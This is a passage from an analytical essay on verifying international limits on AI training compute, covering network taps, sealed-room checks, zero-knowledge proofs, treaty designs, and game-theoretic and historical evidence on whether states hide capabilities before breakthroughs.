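The location check relies on the speed of light. Several servers in known places send a chip coded messages and time its replies. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of that server, because no signal could have made a longer round trip in that time. The check works only if the key with which the chip signs its replies stays secret, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

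Slow links are simpler because inspectors would have to check the cables but not the software. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but an outside connection that is only fast enough to carry text to users, which is too slow for training across many groups.

Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. Progress since then seems modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates secure reporting by AI chips as needing research before governments could rely on it, although Nvidia's H100 already has a version of the feature. Amodo Design, an engineering firm working on network taps, listed 17 pieces of engineering the approach requires and counted only four as active, according to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source prototype tap.

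Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre do not need chips that report their own location. But these inspectors also see more than the chips' location, so relying on less advanced technology worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

Several layers can be much better than one, depending on how governments respond to alarms. Suppose each of the six layers would catch a violation half the time and raise a false alarm 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A government that reacted to any single alarm would catch 98 per cent of violations but face a false alarm 11 per cent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 9. If it waited for alarms from two layers, it would still catch 89 per cent of violations, while false alarms would fall to 0.6 per cent and the ratio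 would rise to about 157.

The three layers that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and espionage) are probably less independent than Baker and colleagues claim. Restricting travel, telling each employee less and automating research would weaken all three at once. These layers are also the closest to ready.

### One training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a company declares a run half that size. Its site has 4,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly an H100's speed in practice. The run will use 1,000 of them for just over two weeks.

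The later steps below adapt a design from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. Cankaya traces what happens when a user sends a request to a finished model. Training would be harder to monitor, because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world.

1. Inspectors count the chips and compare them with the manufacturer's sales records. The count shows how much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis.
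2. The company declares which chips it will use, for how long and for how many operations. A series of declarations reveals how often it trains new models and how large its experiments are.
3. Network taps turn the data entering and leaving the cluster into *hashes*, short codes that change if the data change but cannot be turned back into the data. Only the hashes leave the building. A dishonest tap could hide information in their timing or in the light that carries them, so the company recomputes every hash and sends the signal on through its own equipment.
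4. The other government picks some hashes at random. The company must bring the original data behind them to a sealed room inside its own data centre, and it fails the check if the data are missing or do not match.
5. In the room, each side uses its own computer to repeat the sampled work. Secrets are most exposed here, because equipment that the rival controls now holds the company's code and data. The room therefore has tightly controlled connections to the outside, and no result leaves until the two computers agree.
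6. The room releases only the result. Even this could leak a little, because a computer could produce a wrong answer on purpose and so signal one bit of information. The two sides agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

In this design, neither government has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers that essential, because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Here, both sides have to inspect only parts that contain no computing logic, such as glass fibres and one-way optical links.

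Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the other side checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1 per cent of records were false, 300 random checks would find at least one false record 95 per cent of the time, regardless of the run's length. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps of this kind and states that they supply only raw evidence, which other checks must interpret.

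The last task is to confirm the total computation. In a 30-day month, the 4,000 chips provide 2.88 million chip-hours, of which the declared run uses about 347,000. The company could have broken the limit only by secretly doing as much work again, which would take another 12 per cent of the site's chip-hours. If checks on the run and on everything else at the site leave only 5 per cent of the chips' time unexplained, the run cannot have exceeded about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the checks can confirm compliance without explaining every hour.

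This margin depends on how efficiently hidden work could use the chips. If it could use them twice as efficiently, the other side could leave only 6 per cent of chip time unexplained. Unexplained time also adds up. At 5 per cent a month, it would be enough for an entire run at the limit after five months. A year of monthly reports could therefore fail to confirm compliance even if each one looked acceptable.

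A power meter provides an independent check on total computation, but a weak one by itself. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the energy a calculation uses depends on the format of its numbers and the data it processes, and a meter cannot determine either for hidden work. A verifier could narrow the estimate by re-running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy, but none can do this yet, and differences in chips, firmware and cooling would make the comparison inexact.

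The system would also produce false alarms. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it checked two million a day and a technical fault made one check in a million fail, it would raise about two false alarms a day. Treating each as cheating would soon end the agreement, while dismissing them all would give a cheat an easy excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends by identifying either an error or a violation. That would help, but the later stages would reveal more, so an honest company would have to expose secrets because of technical faults.

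### A proof that hid the method

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Cankaya hopes such proofs will eventually replace the sealed room. Google's quantum computing researchers publicly tried one in 2026.

In March, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography protecting Bitcoin and many other systems with far fewer resources than earlier estimates. They published the resource requirements but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would perform. One circuit needed at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and 90 million of the operations that take most of the time. The other needed 1,450 qubits but only 70 million of these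 operations. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes, nearly a twentyfold reduction in physical qubits from earlier estimates.

Defenders needed to know the resources a quantum attack would require so they could plan when to replace their cryptography, but attackers would have wanted the circuits for carrying it out. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that Google consulted the US government first, and urges other research teams to do the same.

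The proof relied on testing. A program generated random test inputs from a hash of the secret circuit, so that Google could not choose easy ones. It then ran the circuit on those inputs and counted its qubits and operations. Google published a cryptographic certificate that the program had run correctly, which anyone could check without seeing the circuit.

The secret lasted about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published complete circuits that used about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, had expected something like this, and explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team had already published the main idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Another researcher had also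 found flaws that could have let the proof software accept invalid circuits, and Google fixed them.

Babbush and colleagues, including Gidney, had argued that it was time to stop publishing such methods. Gidney now thinks the team should simply have published. A proof draws attention to a problem and reveals that a solution exists, which may be the hardest part to discover. It also reveals who knows the secret.

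The proof itself worked, since Schrottenloher's circuits show that the claimed resource requirements were realistic, but it could not stop anyone from finding the method independently. A company that proved it had stayed under a treaty limit would attract less attention than one announcing a breakthrough. Still, if outsiders could test the finished model and found it unusually good for its confirmed total, they would know that the company had a better method and would start looking for it.

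A proof about a training run would also leave more unproved than Google's proof, which fully covered a claim about a fixed digital object. A company could prove that it had performed a calculation correctly, but not that its other chips had been idle, so verification would still require the inventory, the taps and the search for hidden data centres.

Organisations that want to cooperate can already use a simpler method, inspecting a piece of code together and running it on private data from several organisations. Lawfare describes a demonstration of this by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Hostile governments would need much stronger protection, because each would expect the other to attack the equipment.

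### Daley's feedback loop

The confirmed total is the kind of information Daley worries about. He considers a limited agreement that would let the United States and China keep developing AI but require them to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check those runs. He argues that even this agreement would set off the loop he describes, in which fear of leaks leads to restricted access and the resulting doubt leads to demands for more access.

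Better technology can increase the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. AI that detects a forbidden run from a few power readings can also combine those readings with satellite images and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected country must also consider what a future system might learn from data the monitors have stored. It therefore assumes the worst when deciding how much to share, and may want to share less if its rival has better analysts.

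A treaty's domestic opponents can point to any conceivable evasion, as they did with underground cavities. Meeting their demands requires more intrusive monitoring, which alarms security officials on the other side.

Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means that monitors should be able to separate the claim about compliance from everything else they might learn, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The factory-exit sensor used under the 1987 missile treaty was an early example, and Cankaya's sealed room would do something similar for computing.

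Nobody has shown that filterability would work against a hostile state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, far less than a whole treaty would need. The rules also would not restrict spies, who could combine the official results with whatever else they knew. Daley proposes that experts from both countries test the equipment together before negotiations, so that they can agree on what it detects and leaks. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests over two decades, but it would have to happen much faster for AI.

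He also wants monitors to find violations during the training run, because once a company has trained and copied a forbidden model, discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Cankaya's design lets governments re-examine old records with better software, which could deter a cheater that fears later punishment. It would do little to deter one that expects the model to protect it from punishment, so at least some checks would have to happen during training.

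The loop seems easiest to avoid when the treaty requires monitors to check only something narrow, such as whether a run stayed below a limit. They can report that without describing the run. But if the other government wants to know whether a company has found a much better way to train models, the answer is itself the secret, and monitors can filter out little without withholding the answer. METR encountered this problem at Anthropic, where the company most wanted to remove the most informative evidence.

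### Two treaties and better methods

A limit on operations becomes weaker as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice the computation behind DeepSeek's R1. Monitors could confirm every total correctly while developers came closer to the capability the monitors were supposed to prevent. Two recent treaty designs deal with this in nearly opposite ways.

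*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, would restrict the research itself. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the higher threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. Small experiments on better methods would therefore remain possible outside monitored facilities.

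The draft addresses this gap by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. They could also change the thresholds, for example to compensate for better methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that new development methods could make the treaty less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later MIRI paper, describes its work on verifying such bans as early-stage and argues that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power.

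The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to monitor. Monitoring it would depend heavily on people talking, and a secret project might need only a few people. The ban would also make silence almost useless as evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because researchers who obeyed it would have no new methods to publish and those who broke it would hide theirs.

Plan A would instead publish the research. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, released it in 2026 as a proposal for how the United States should handle superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan's central element as a joint regulatory regime with China, which Washington proposes after concluding that it cannot control AI while the race continues.

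Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses the plan's most radical feature, total research transparency, in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Anyone could see nearly everything that AI company researchers can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret, even from the researchers.

The plan can separate weights from methods because weights take up far more data. It would limit data leaving the research sites to about one megabyte a second. A written description of a method could leave almost instantly, while a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days even if nothing else used the connection. This is a form of filterability, although it protects the weights rather than the secret Daley had in mind.

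If methods were public, the two governments could see new ones as they appeared and agree to ban those they considered dangerous. They would also try to slow improvements in methods, so that most progress came from larger training runs, which monitors can measure more easily. Companies would have less reason to look for better methods, since their competitors would get them immediately.

Cotra argues that openness would make rules much easier to enforce, because thousands of outside experts, including competitors' staff, could check compliance themselves. When METR prepared its report on four companies' internal models, it had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew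 of any unlocked doors.

Plan A would require laboratories to publish almost everything, so a gap in a laboratory's records would be strong evidence of a violation. A secret project that had never published would leave no such gap, but the disappearance of well-known researchers from public work might reveal it, much as missing papers revealed a secret project in 1942.

A secret project would also benefit from everyone else's openness. The plan's designers make a very rough guess that about two-thirds of progress in methods would leak to secret projects, compared with about one-seventh under the most closed arrangement they considered. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. This makes the search for hidden chips more important, since a secret project with the best public methods would need fewer chips.

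This would be extremely difficult politically. Cotra writes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The leading side would have the most to lose by agreeing, a problem Daley also sees with much milder monitoring.

The AI Futures Project considers either treaty better than a race. Lifland (2026) writes for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Any monitoring system would therefore have to keep working for years as methods improve. Cotra expects governments to settle for less than total transparency and rely on outside auditors. Companies and governments would then have to negotiate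 what the auditors may see and publish, and would probably find it hardest to agree about new training methods.

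## Arguments that secrecy may not rise, or may do no harm

Monitoring measures such as sealed rooms, network taps and outside auditors are worthwhile only if rivals would otherwise hide too much and the hiding would do harm. Both assumptions can be disputed. States sometimes show off their best weapons, and refusing to show anything can also reveal information. In some models of technology races, competitors take fewer risks when they know less about each other. The historical evidence may also be biased, because historians mostly study technologies whose secrecy turned out to matter.

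### Why states sometimes reveal

A weapon nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but has not yet told the Americans. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real problem. Some military advantages last only while the rival is unaware of them, but they cannot influence the rival in peacetime unless it knows about them.

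Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), expect a state to show such a capability more readily if it could replace the capability with another one, and if the rival may be unable to counter it. In a simple version of this trade-off, revealing pays if

$$I > c\,(1-r)\,W$$

where *I* is the influence gained now, *W* is what the capability would be worth in a war, *c* is the chance that revealing it lets the rival neutralise it, and *r* is the share of the loss that the state could make good by other means. Suppose *W* is 100, *I* is 20 and *c* is 0.6. Revealing a capability that the state could mostly replace (*r* = 0.8) costs 12 on average, so it pays. Revealing one that it could not replace at all costs 60, so the state keeps it secret. A decisive capability is likely to be hard to replace.

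A state can display a capability selectively, as the United States did when it revealed that it had stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, but not how they worked. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses two of these aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as case studies. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not reliably intercept. The Air Force put the F-117 into service in 1983 but acknowledged it only in November 1988, the same month it showed the B-2 to an invited audience. An essay in War on the Rocks counts both displays as successes against the Soviet Union, which had spent heavily on the kind of air defences these aircraft were built to evade.

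The F-117 had also been in service for five years by then, whereas the pessimistic argument is about the years before a capability works, when a state has less influence to gain by revealing it and more to lose. A rival that hears of an unfinished weapon still has time to copy it or attack. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. It also cites an argument by Meirowitz and Sartori that states hide their arms to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) debates another risk of revealing a technology, that it may spread.

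AI companies have behaved much as the US government did with stealth. OpenAI and Anthropic announced what their unreleased models had achieved in mathematics but kept the training methods secret.

A display can also be a bluff that leaves rivals no better informed. In 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American air force analysts expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

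Green and Long's account is therefore a good reason to expect some openness after a breakthrough, but not much before one.

### What a refusal gives away

A more serious objection is that hiding may not work. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller who can prove a product's quality may gain nothing by keeping quiet. Buyers assume that a silent seller has poor goods. The seller with the best goods therefore proves their quality, then the seller with the next best does, and so on until only the seller with the worst goods is silent.

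The same reasoning applies to arms control. Suppose a treaty permits research on a weapon but bans building it. A state may have done no work, done research only, or started to build, and its rival thinks the three equally likely. The state can admit inspectors, who always discover the truth, or refuse them. The rival then sets sanctions by how far it thinks the work has gone: 0 for no work, 50 for research and 100 for building. If it is unsure, it imposes the average.

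1. If every state refused, the rival would impose sanctions of 50. A state that had done no work could reduce this to 0 by admitting inspectors, so it admits them.
2. A state that refuses must now be either researching or building, so the rival imposes 75. A state that has only done research can reduce this to 50, so it also admits inspectors.
3. Only a state that is building still refuses. The rival knows this and imposes 100.

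The guilty state reveals its guilt even though it keeps every inspector out. If the world worked like this, secrecy could not make a rival's evidence worse, and the second part of the pessimistic argument would be false. Flerov used similar reasoning to draw a correct conclusion from the missing physics papers.

The argument fails if innocent states also have something to protect. Suppose inspectors would learn how to attack a state's air bases, and that this would harm the state as much as sanctions of 80. Even a state that had done no work would then accept sanctions of 50 rather than admit the inspectors. Every state would refuse, so the rival would learn nothing from a refusal.

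In practice, some compliant states have more to protect than others. In the table, the assumed harm from inspection is 80 for some of these states and zero for the rest.

| Compliant states with something to protect | Chance that a state that refuses is building | Sanctions after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 |
| Half | 50% | 62.5 |
| Nine in ten | 36% | 52 |
| All | 33% | 50 |

The rival's suspicion started at 33 per cent, so a refusal is strong evidence in the first row of the table and no evidence in the last. If more of the compliant states come to fear attack as a decisive capability gets closer, a refusal becomes weaker evidence. This helps a state that is building, because its refusal is harder to tell apart from theirs.

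The outcome also depends on what the rival assumes about states that refuse inspection. Suppose every state loses 60 from being inspected. If the rival treats a refusal as uninformative, it imposes sanctions of 50, so every state refuses and the assumption is correct. If it instead assumes that only states with something to confess refuse, it imposes sanctions of 75. A state that has done no work then admits inspectors to avoid the sanctions, so this assumption is also correct. The rival gets better information with the harsher sanctions, but compliant states are worse off. A state that has done no work loses 60 instead of 50, and one that has done only permitted research faces sanctions of 75 instead of 50.

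Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires that an innocent party can prove its innocence. Even if Iran opened every workshop, it could not now prove how many centrifuges it made after 2021, because the records have a gap. The argument also requires observers to know which way a state would like to mislead them. Britain, for example, refused inspection between the wars because its forces were weaker than others thought.

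Cheaper or more private inspection could give a rival better evidence even about companies that refuse it. If inspection in a sealed room really protected a company's secrets, an honest company would have little reason to refuse, so a refusal would be much more suspicious.

### Why ignorance can make a race safer

Perhaps poor information does no harm, or even helps. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are. If μ is large,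 capability matters more than cutting safety.

For two teams so hostile that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's expects to win half the time. At μ = 2, giving up a little safety would raise its chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk of disaster if it won. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak and less if it is strong. The stronger team always wins, so the risk is greatest when both are weak.

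When both teams know everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.9. The other team can win by cutting its safety to just below 0.7, and it prefers a nearly 70 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

More information can reduce the risk in this model. If the teams are half as hostile and μ is 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each knows both teams' capabilities. But the risk is zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own.

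Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, a state with net performance *k*₁ beats one with *k*₂ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-m(k_1-k_2)\bigr)}$$

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2, 73 per cent if it is 10 and 98 per cent if it is 40.

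Decisiveness determines whether it is safer for the two states to know each other's capabilities or only their own. If they know each other's, states that are far apart become more cautious and states that are close become more reckless. In the main numerical example, shared knowledge is safer when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive in its final stages. If they are right, secrecy would make a race safer near a breakthrough, which is when it would do most harm according to the pessimistic argument.

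They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: little reaction | Missile race of the late 1950s: dangerous build-up |
| Capabilities public | Space race: dangerous competition | Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states stay out |

The space race is the most convincing of these examples. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa is a less convincing example. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990 without starting a regional race, and secrecy may well have helped prevent one. But the superpowers most likely to punish it were far ahead, so it is odd to call the gap small.

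The missile race is evidence that ignorance can also make a race more dangerous. The United States built so many missiles partly because it could not see how few the Soviet Union had. The atomic bomb is another example. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. They also write that American, Soviet and German physicists published major results on fission as late as 1942, but this is hard to reconcile with the near silence of American journals from mid-1940.

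### Racing and restraint

In both models, every competitor has already entered the race and chooses only how careful to be. Competitors cannot agree to stop if the others do, so they have no use for evidence about whether a rival is keeping a promise. The only information that matters is how capable each competitor is.

Rivals who hold back need to know about each other's conduct. In the repeated game, the value of restraint drops without limit as the likelihood ratio of alarms falls towards 1. Two governments with no evidence about each other's conduct cannot sustain restraint in that game, even if their ignorance would make them more careful in a race.

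Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their conduct depend on what others do. They cite Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), which analyses a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares others in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two states. States would need some idea of each other's capabilities to know whether it could work.

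Some of the warning about information does apply here. Two governments that discover they are almost level may each be more tempted to break an agreement, because a small step could put either ahead. Monitors could reduce this danger by reporting whether each side has kept to the limits, but not how good its technology is. (Slower reports can also help in the repeated game, but there the reason is that they reduce the harm done by false alarms.) A check that confirms only how much computation a training run used comes close to this kind of report. It would not satisfy a government that plans to sabotage any project about to succeed, because that government needs to know how capable the project is.

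### Secrets across many technologies

The uranium papers and the *Yamato* are famous partly because their secrets mattered. Suppose secrecy rises before a breakthrough in only 20 of 100 technologies. If historians write about half of those 20 but only two of the other 80, then ten of their twelve cases will show rising secrecy. A reader would conclude that secrecy usually rises, even though it does so for only one technology in five. The bias can also run the other way, because historians can't write about projects that stay secret.

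A fairer test would cover many technologies, including unremarkable ones, and American patent secrecy orders are one of the few available measures that do. An inventor who applies for a patent has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Patent officials screen the applications and send some to defence agencies. If an agency judges that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention.

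Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 applications. Orders peaked in 1943 and 1944, although patenting had fallen by almost half by 1943. At the height of the war, officials ordered secrecy for more than half of the applications in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

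Officials seem to have picked important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited these inventions more than one and a half times as often as they cited a typical patent from the same field and year. That fits the idea that governments hide what is most valuable, but an invention can be valuable without being close to a breakthrough. One reviewer described judging inventions by whether they had a direct bearing on the war and whether they could help the enemy, and neither criterion depends on how near a technology is to success.

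In November 1945 the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders at once, and fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year. Radar had not become less advanced, so the war must explain most of the secrecy. But most of the remaining orders were for nuclear energy, the field with the best claim to a decisive capability. This modestly supports a link between secrecy and decisive capabilities, although the evidence comes from after the breakthrough. Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of the main analysis because they were very different from the others, so the study cannot show what happened to secrecy as the bomb came closer.

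The orders do appear to have kept information from the public. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and found that, from 1945, those from secret patents became markedly more common in other patents and in books. This is good evidence that secrecy made public sources less informative, but not that it misled a foreign government, because that government might have had spies.

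Secrecy also seems to have slowed later invention. Among patents by firms and inventors outside the government's main research programme, those kept secret longer were less likely to be cited later. An innocent state's secrecy could therefore delay a dangerous technology as well as alarm a rival, though the delay would be small if the rival's own scientists were just as good.

The peacetime figures are harder to interpret. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then varied between about 4,100 and 5,100 for the next 20 years. The early rise may not be due to missiles and hydrogen bombs, because the national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 let orders stand without review until March 1979. The total therefore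 included secrets that nobody had reconsidered for years. In 1963, for example, officials imposed an order on radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, but the order lasted until 1975.

New secrecy orders are a better guide to timing than the total in force. According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, officials imposed between 45 and 132 new orders a year from fiscal year 2015 to 2023, then 356 in 2024 and 102 in 2025. The total grew almost every year, reaching 6,471 in 2024, because officials imposed 1,195 orders over the ten years to 2024 and lifted only 244.

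The 2024 jump in secrecy orders could have come from a change in how the Navy and Air Force handled their own and their contractors' patents, rather than from approaching breakthroughs. The two services requested almost four-fifths of that year's orders, and none of the orders applied to private inventors. The published figures list the agencies but not the technologies. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) notes that the list of subjects that trigger a review is also secret. The latest version the public can read, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

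To test whether secrecy rises near a breakthrough, researchers would need the number of new secrecy orders in each field and year, and independent dates for when experts began to expect success. They would then compare fields that had a breakthrough with similar fields that did not. Gross's wartime records could support part of such a study. Patent data would still miss much of AI, because a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret doesn't file a patent application that officials could order kept secret.
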